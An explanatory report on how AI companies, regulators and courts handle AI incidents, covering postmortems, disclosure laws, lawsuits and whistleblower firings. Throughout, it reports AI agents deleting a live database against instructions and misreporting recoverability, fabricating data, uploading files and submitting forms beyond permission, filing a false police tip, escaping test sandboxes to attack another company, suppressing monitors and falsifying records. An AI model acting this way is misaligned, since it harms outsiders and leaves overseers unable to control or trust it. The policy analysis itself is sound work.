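- In January 2026, after Grok had made sexualised images of women and children, X, the social network where Grok operates, restricted its editing of photographs of real people, as DW reported. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* later judged that the limits had "only partial success at best".
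- In March, X was investigating racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).
- In August, Grok made false accusations against Musk and blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A prompt injection is text that someone plants for a model to read as an instruction.

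These incidents have different immediate causes, so no single repair would have prevented them all. Reviewing prompt changes, for example, does not affect image editing. If the incidents share a cause, it is probably in xAI's earlier decisions about how much to test before a release and how much offensive material to risk. None of xAI's explanations addresses those decisions. Musk blamed users for the images, warning that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences", and in July 2026 xAI sued one of them, according to Masnick and Bode. New Mexico blames the company. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit, filed on 1 December, alleges that the company ignored warnings from its own staff.

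### Operational failures

Replit and Amazon both had trouble with coding agents that had access to live systems, but they described it differently. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He didn't suggest that Lemkin should have been more careful. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, and offered Lemkin a refund.

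In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The user was an Amazon engineer. Amazon added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had contacted it about the problem, and that the same mistake could have happened with any tool or without one.

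Misconfigured access explains why the agent was able to make a harmful change, but not why it chose to make it. The access and the agent's choice could both count as causes under the NESS test. Amazon may be right that a person with the same access could have caused the same interruption, but saying "not AI" rules out the agent's choice as a cause without giving any evidence about it.

It also doesn't explain why an engineer let the agent act alone. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of their developers to use the tool every week and were tracking adoption closely. That pressure may have had nothing to do with the interruption, but an investigator using CAST would ask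 about it. Amazon has a long-established internal review process, and the Financial Times learned of an internal report on this incident, so Amazon's engineers may know far more than the company has published.

Amazon's fixes include mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which makes more sense as a response to a missing control than to a single user's error. In the hierarchy of corrective actions that hospitals use, however, a second person's check is among the weaker actions, while separating databases, as Replit did, is among the stronger ones.

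Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is the most technical of the company accounts. It traces several weeks of user complaints about worsening answers from Claude to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic denied some users' suspicion that it was lowering quality to save money. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of task. It affected few requests until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic admitted that its tests hadn't detected what users were noticing, and that its privacy rules had made it harder for engineers to examine the bad answers. It promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that customers use.

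A company wrote its most detailed incident report about bugs in its servers. Nobody was badly hurt, no person looked reckless, and the model itself wasn't at fault. Candor is easiest under those conditions, which may explain the detail.

### The move to routine disclosure

Most of these explanations followed public complaints or press reports. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing reports of incidents that outsiders might never have discovered.

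On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself, in summaries of its own earlier work, to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
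- A model looked for other people's leaked access keys online, failed to get the earnings data it wanted and made the figures up.
- On two occasions, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training exercises exchanged answers through an internal software service.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting sites so that they could share it, although they had instructions to use only local files.

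OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

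OpenAI attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and to its models improving faster than it expected. Both may be true, but such a general explanation is unlikely to account equally well for made-up earnings data and an unauthorised file upload. These disclosures are more like the short reports that Danish controllers file than finished investigations. They are still valuable because the industry has had no good way to collect near misses.

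Anthropic followed on 9 October with a report on what it called unintended model actions. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way and that the department processed none of them. The clinic's agent acted similarly when it lost its calendar tool.

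Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). By then Anthropic had announced that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its early repairs concentrated on those tests and apparently didn't cover a form-filling exercise. Anthropic made these repairs before it had found out where else models could reach the live internet.

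In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

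That is a real gap and an operational failure, but it is a poor explanation on its own, because nobody can list every harmful thing that a model might do on a random website. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to lie to murder detectives. Anthropic's fix is better than its explanation because it doesn't depend on a complete list. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

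The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they complained mainly about the delay and reminded Anthropic that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI's deadlines would have made little difference if Anthropic had adopted them, because they apply only after somebody has noticed an incident, and most of the delay came before that. A promise to review test records within a set time would have helped more.

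### The accounts side by side

The table below gives one reading of ten selected accounts. They cover well-known cases in which the company published some explanation, so they can't show how companies usually respond.

| Account | Cause named | Points to | How far back it goes | Main fix | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Tay (2016) | Coordinated abuse of a weakness | Users, then the company | Preparation for launch | Withdrawal | Apology |
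| Google, Gemini images (2024) | Two tuning faults | Model | Tuning | Pause and more testing | Apology |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | Combined training changes, a missing test and a bad decision | Process and unnamed decision-makers | Decision to launch | Behaviour can block a launch | None beyond restoring the old model |
| xAI, Grok in May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt change | Employee | Avoided review | Published prompts and stricter review | None |
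| xAI, Grok in July 2025 | Old instructions revived by accident | Code | Update the night before | Code removed and system rebuilt | Apology |
| Replit, deleted database (2025) | Agent could reach live data | Product | Design of the product | Separate databases | Apology and refund |
| Anthropic, three bugs (2025) | Server and software faults | Process | Weak tests | Continuous testing | None mentioned |
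| Amazon, cloud interruption (2026) | Misconfigured access | Employee, as "user" | Access settings | Mandatory peer review | None; no customer enquiries reported |
| OpenAI, six incidents (2026) | Weak controls and fast-improving models | Process and models | General state of security | Disclosure procedure | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, police tip (2026) | Instructions didn't forbid it | Process | Wording of the task | Live internet turned off | Police notified |

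The fixes are often more informative than the named causes, and are probably a better guide to what a company thinks went wrong. Amazon blamed a user and then introduced peer review, which suggests that one engineer could previously get this access without a colleague's approval. xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, which shows that they had been able to.

Only OpenAI's account of GPT-4o presents a release decision as a mistake. The other companies mostly describe faults in software, settings or instructions, and say little about who accepted the risk. None of the accounts mentions schedules or targets, though a company could do so without naming anyone.

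Suppliers don't appear in the table, and customers hardly do. This doesn't necessarily contradict *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025), which argues that AI companies push responsibility onto the people who use their products. Much of the paper's evidence is about what companies say before anything goes wrong, such as ChatGPT's reminder to check important information. A company that has already told customers to check everything may not see customers' mistakes as incidents it has to explain.

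### Who responds after harm

The AI Incident Database gives a wider view, though still not a representative one. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents it contained in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, mostly from the news media. The database's editors had begun marking responses from the companies that developed or used the AI system, and had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents.

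Richards and colleagues read them and found that 97% were not official responses, which left only five that were. (The paper gives the total once as 64, but the percentage fits 163.) The rest recorded reactions from other people, such as victims and lawmakers, or remarks that a company had made when a journalist or regulator asked. Those remarks often blamed someone else. When Sports Illustrated published articles under the names of writers who seemed not to exist, its publisher blamed the supplier of the articles. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer said that hospitals could adjust it. Both companies shifted blame to a supplier or to customers while answering questions, rather than in reports of their own.

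One might expect more responses when it is obvious who is responsible. Richards and colleagues found the opposite:

| Who developed and deployed the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a marked response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody identified | 9.4% | 29% |

About 80% of the incidents in which nobody was identified involved deepfakes. In a New Jersey case, students circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised and demanded action, the school taught students about misuse of AI, and the police investigated but never recovered the images. The parents, school and police had not made the software, but they took on forward-looking responsibility, partly because there was no company to hold to account.

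The type of victim may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused members of the public, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases. The database also depends heavily on English-language news and a handful of energetic volunteers, and it can miss what companies publish. For Gemini, the response Richards and colleagues discuss is a short statement on X without an apology, although Raghavan's blog post contained an apology and an explanation.

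METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is narrower and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. It reached that view before its investigation at OpenAI, where it found agents falsifying parts of their own records.

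The scores measure how serious each case was, so readers can't use the catalogue to determine what caused the cases. They also can't use it to tell which company's agents behave worst. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and received two from anonymous companies. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. METR included every public incident it found described in enough detail, so Anthropic's total largely reflects how much it publishes. Anyone who ranked the companies by these numbers could rank the most open one worst, the same problem as with Edmondson's hospital units.

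## How do reporting laws and lawsuits affect what companies disclose?

A company that describes its failures frankly can look worse than one that keeps quiet, and it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Suppose the clinic publishes the sentence "The manager skipped the review because the deadline left no time for it." Other clinics can learn from that. But a patient whose cancer was diagnosed two months late because of a cancelled appointment can use it to show the clinic was negligent, so the clinic's lawyer will probably suggest deleting it.

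Hoefer sees the same problem for AI developers. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove much the same things.

The patient has a strong claim to see that sentence. If nobody can make the clinic pay compensation, it saves money by skipping reviews, while patients suffer the resulting harm. A court can hardly award compensation for negligence without finding out who neglected what, and the clinic holds most of the evidence. A rule that kept the clinic's findings secret might improve them, but it would leave the patient with only a cancelled appointment and a form letter as evidence.

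### What companies have to report

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. California's is SB 53, passed in 2025, which covers developers of the largest models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
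2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act are based on harm that has already happened. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are brief, so a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it.

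| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four incidents above | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
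| Causes | A short description, with the reason the incident qualifies | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The third row shows the biggest difference for prevention. Under the Code, a company has to explain which of the model's outputs led to the incident, what produced those outputs and which safeguards failed. In California, a developer could leave out the causes and tell officials only that agents had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems.

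The EU's rules also set better deadlines, because they separate the first report from the final one. No company can do a proper root-cause analysis in two days, and one that has to name a cause quickly will tend to name the most obvious one. Anthropic changed its first explanation of its own incidents after only six weeks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues found that its final version adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier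 AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

OpenAI's agents attacked another company for more than two days, and California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Zaheed Kara reports this in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI.

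Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident in the definition. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in caused nothing close to that harm, which rules out the second kind.

The fourth is more debatable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. But the examples METR found were small and easy to spot, so it would be hard to argue that they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

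METR also found them weeks after the attack, on its third visit to OpenAI. A company may therefore have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must report it, but SB 53 doesn't require a thorough investigation. A company that looks less carefully will find less deception and have less to report.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing this narrower one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen the law. The request may also have served its own interests, since OpenAI had already published much of what a stricter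 law might require and its competitors would have to follow the same rules.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Companies also don't have to report near misses, although those that follow the Code should mention related ones when they report a serious incident. It is also unclear how far the rules apply to a case like this, because the AI Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, and about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

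So even under the stricter European rules, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to tell anyone about the message board in May or the alert on 27 June. A report at either point could have been much more useful than one in late July, because it would have come before the attack.

### Washington's demands and advice

According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October 2026 to immediately report any incident with their models and repair the damage, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to do this. The task force's instruction isn't a statute, however, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

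The day after that meeting, three federal agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology) issued a set of voluntary practices for dealing with incidents that happen while companies train and test advanced agents. Their central term is a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set up. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it generally doesn't count if an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read.

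This definition is much better than California's for learning from incidents. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably also the 5 July break-in to OpenAI's own software service, which harmed no outsider. It also doesn't require companies to estimate whether an event raised the risk of catastrophe. The agencies separately define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they offer channels for reporting near misses too.

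After an incident, the agencies advise companies to:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- keep logs that nobody can secretly alter
- analyse the root causes and write a report
- strengthen the controls before restarting the system

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after closing the routes it knew about, so it arguably followed the last piece of advice before it was given. If OpenAI had done a root-cause analysis first, it might have found the message board. But the practices are voluntary, and a company that follows them carefully will produce the kind of document its lawyers worry about.

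### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much older and broader legal claims instead of SB 53. Unfair competition covers misleading the public, and public nuisance covers conditions that endanger the community, such as a polluted water supply.

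*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total could vary widely depending on what a court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 for eighty violations, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers separately.

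Bonta's central argument is that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks, and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task.
2. It deliberately removed safeguards from them for internal tests.
3. It ran those tests in an environment that the models could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.
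4. So an attack on an outsider was "entirely foreseeable".
5. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it tested its models securely and monitored them well, which was misleading.

The argument requires only that OpenAI knew agents under test might get out and hack something, not that anyone there predicted an attack on Hugging Face. Step 3 is the most open to dispute. Before May, OpenAI could say that it had built a reasonable sandbox and didn't know about the flaws in it. That excuse is much weaker for the tests it resumed on 7 July, two days after finding that the service had been broken into.

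Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Companies leave this sort of cause out of their own reports. The claim may be true, but it is still an allegation, and proving it would require internal messages or testimony. If the case reaches that stage, OpenAI may have to say under oath who approved the restart, which neither its own report nor METR's investigation revealed.

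Bonta also objects to blaming the agents. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He is right about blame, but investigators still have to study what the machines did. Anthropic, for example, learned more about its own training decisions by taking its model's misalignment seriously.

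OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. His first point resembles Reason's substitution test, since other companies' models broke out of their tests too. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that groups such as METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on prompts to control the models they test. If the whole industry worked this way, OpenAI looks less unusual, but that doesn't make the practice safe, and courts don't always accept an industry's habits as a defence.

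### What the suit does with OpenAI's disclosures

Bonta draws considerably on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint's counts of agents on the message board and in the attack match those METR and Redwood published after an investigation OpenAI invited.

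OpenAI also got little credit for its openness. Bonta dismisses its published accounts as "self-serving". A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that inviting METR in would give a future plaintiff figures to use in a lawsuit.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned that number from the state. OpenAI's disclosure in September had described six incidents. Some of the 80 may have been minor, since "lost control" could cover anything from a forbidden web search to a break-in. People outside the company need to see the list to judge how serious the incidents were.

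Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide it. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it cooperated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, reports that 15 states have also demanded transparency from the company.

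Bonta wants the missing information so that these incidents can be "analyzed and prevented", which is a forward-looking reason. But he is also the one who sues, and aviation keeps prevention and litigation separate. Before handing over a frank analysis of 80 incidents, any competent lawyer for OpenAI would consider how it would read in a legal complaint.

Lawyers also tend to summarise evidence in ways that help their side. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published timeline, one of its own alerts led to the discovery on 19 and 20 July, although Hugging Face had announced the break-in by then. The difference hardly helps OpenAI, but it matters for judging whether the monitoring worked.

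Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company said about its safeguards. Headwaters Wire reports that he accuses it of failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. A company could reduce the risk of a suit like this by improving its monitoring, but it would be easier to promise less and describe the monitoring more vaguely.

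### Three researchers lose their jobs

Companies also learn about problems from employees, and employees watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

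OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

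The two accounts could partly overlap, because someone can break a reasonable rule while raising a genuine safety concern. AI companies need rules about sensitive information, since a careless message could reveal an unpatched flaw or a method for training dangerous models. A just culture doesn't protect every well-intentioned disclosure.

It would help to know what the rule was, whether the three knew about it, whether colleagues had done the same without being punished, and how OpenAI handled earlier cases unrelated to safety. These questions are close to Reason's. Dekker's worry about who decides what conduct is unacceptable also applies, because OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. An outside reviewer with access to the messages could probably answer most of these questions without publishing them.

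SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for disclosing information they reasonably believe reveals a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

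An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so an employee could be protected for giving information to the attorney general but not for giving it to METR, even when the company has hired or invited METR to find such problems. The threshold is also a problem, because if the Hugging Face break-in wasn't serious enough to be a critical safety incident, an employee who warned about something similar couldn't be sure of protection.

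Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining researchers may report less if they can't tell which kinds of conversation are safe, as Danish and Dutch air traffic controllers did when they felt exposed. If OpenAI's account is correct, it has a strong interest in explaining the rule clearly enough for its researchers to follow it.

### What each remedy would cost

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. It says developers should have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases should be investigated independently. Developers should also have to preserve specified data, and it should be easier to tell whose AI agent took an action. GovAI wants lawmakers to try safe harbours, which are promises of lighter treatment for those who report early and candidly. It also recommends requiring developers to plan fixes that someone then checks, and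 sharing the lessons with the whole industry.

Independent investigation would fix the main weakness of METR's inquiry at OpenAI, where the company chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance. An investigator with legal powers could interview the people who restarted the tests. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from cooperating again, but that matters less when they can't refuse. The main drawback is that few people have the skills, and many of them work for AI companies or depend on those companies for access. More people would also handle dangerous models and trade secrets. Someone would also have to decide which cases are serious enough to investigate, which could easily bring back California's problem with thresholds.

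Companies would face less risk in reporting candidly if the law limited how their reports could be used in court. California already has a similar rule for repairs. If a company improves its safeguards after an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company had been negligent. The rule encourages companies to fix problems, but it is much less clear that it protects an analysis of what went wrong.

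Lawmakers could copy the American rule for aviation and keep finished investigation reports out of lawsuits for damages. This would harm victims more in AI than in aviation, because a plane crash leaves wreckage and an independent agency collects the facts, while the transcripts, the training records and often the model itself belong to the defendant after an AI incident. A fairer rule would protect only the analysis. The clinic's patients could then get the log showing 60 cancellations and the date of the skipped review, but not the internal discussion of why it happened. However, companies would have a reason to put awkward facts into documents labelled "analysis", and judges would have to separate the two.

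### Making concealment cost more than candour

Another approach is to punish companies for hiding incidents and go easy on those that report them. Whether this works depends on how much an incident would cost the company if it became public, how likely concealment is to be discovered, and how large the fine for concealment is. In a made-up example, suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million if it became public, with $1 million in compensation and $9 million in penalties. If the company conceals it, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the company pays the $10 million plus a $1 million fine for concealment.

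| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reports, with no safe harbour | $10 million |
| Conceals | 20% of $11 million = $2.2 million |
| Reports, with a safe harbour that waives penalties | $1 million |

Without the safe harbour, concealing an incident costs a company much less than reporting it. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%. With the safe harbour, reporting costs less than concealment, and the victims still get their compensation.

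Whether a safe harbour leads a company to report depends on how the cost divides between compensation and penalties. If the victims were owed $9 million and the penalties came to $1 million, reporting would cost $9 million even with the safe harbour, and the company would still do better to conceal the incident. Lawmakers could encourage reporting by cutting compensation, but the victims would then bear the cost. For incidents with large losses, lawmakers would need to raise the fine or the chance of discovery instead.

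Several of GovAI's other proposals would make incidents more likely to be discovered. If the agents had carried reliable identification, Hugging Face might have known within hours whose they were. Requiring companies to keep their logs could let an investigator find an incident months later. Protecting employees who report concealment would probably help most, because employees often know about an incident before outsiders do.

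A safe harbour can also be unfair and weaken deterrence. A company could take reckless risks, report each incident promptly and never be penalised. The American aviation programme dealt with this by excluding deliberate violations, accidents and people with recent violations. A similar rule for AI might protect a company's first report of agents escaping, but not a second one after it had restarted the tests without finding out why they escaped. That would give the company a reason to do the root-cause analysis, though it could also lead to legal disputes.

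The calculation assumes that the company knows about the incident. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false police tip, and a company can't be penalized for concealing something it hasn't found. A law that punishes only knowing concealment could even reward companies for not looking. A duty to monitor and keep records would reduce that problem, but it would cost money and reduce the privacy of people whose conversations are logged.

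### Incidents beyond the largest developers

Matias and Zhang think all these laws cover too few organisations. New York decides whom to regulate partly by how much money and computing power went into training a model. They argue that these are poor guides to how dangerous an agent is, which depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The developer of such a model usually can't see what people do with it, so if only the developer had to report incidents, most of what goes wrong would go unreported.

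They therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in putting a model to use. The clinic's agent, for example, might run on a small open model with a calendar tool from one company and a template from another. The laws discussed here for the largest developers would not require anyone to report the 60 cancelled appointments, even though thousands of other clinics might use the same template.

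People close to an incident also notice things that automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. A reception worker who hears from three angry patients in one morning may well be the first to notice that the agent is malfunctioning.

Hospitals already collect far more reports than they can analyse, and a state office would soon do the same if every business with a misbehaving agent reported to it. Small organisations also can't do a root-cause analysis of a model they didn't build. It would be more manageable to have them fill in a short form and require large developers to investigate fully, provided that the form named the model and tools so that someone could spot a pattern.

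Matias and Zhang also think that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that science doesn't yet have reliable ways to prevent this. This is a problem for every proposal that relies on investigators. Even if a law requires a company to hand over its agent's complete chain of thought within 15 days, that chain of thought may be false.
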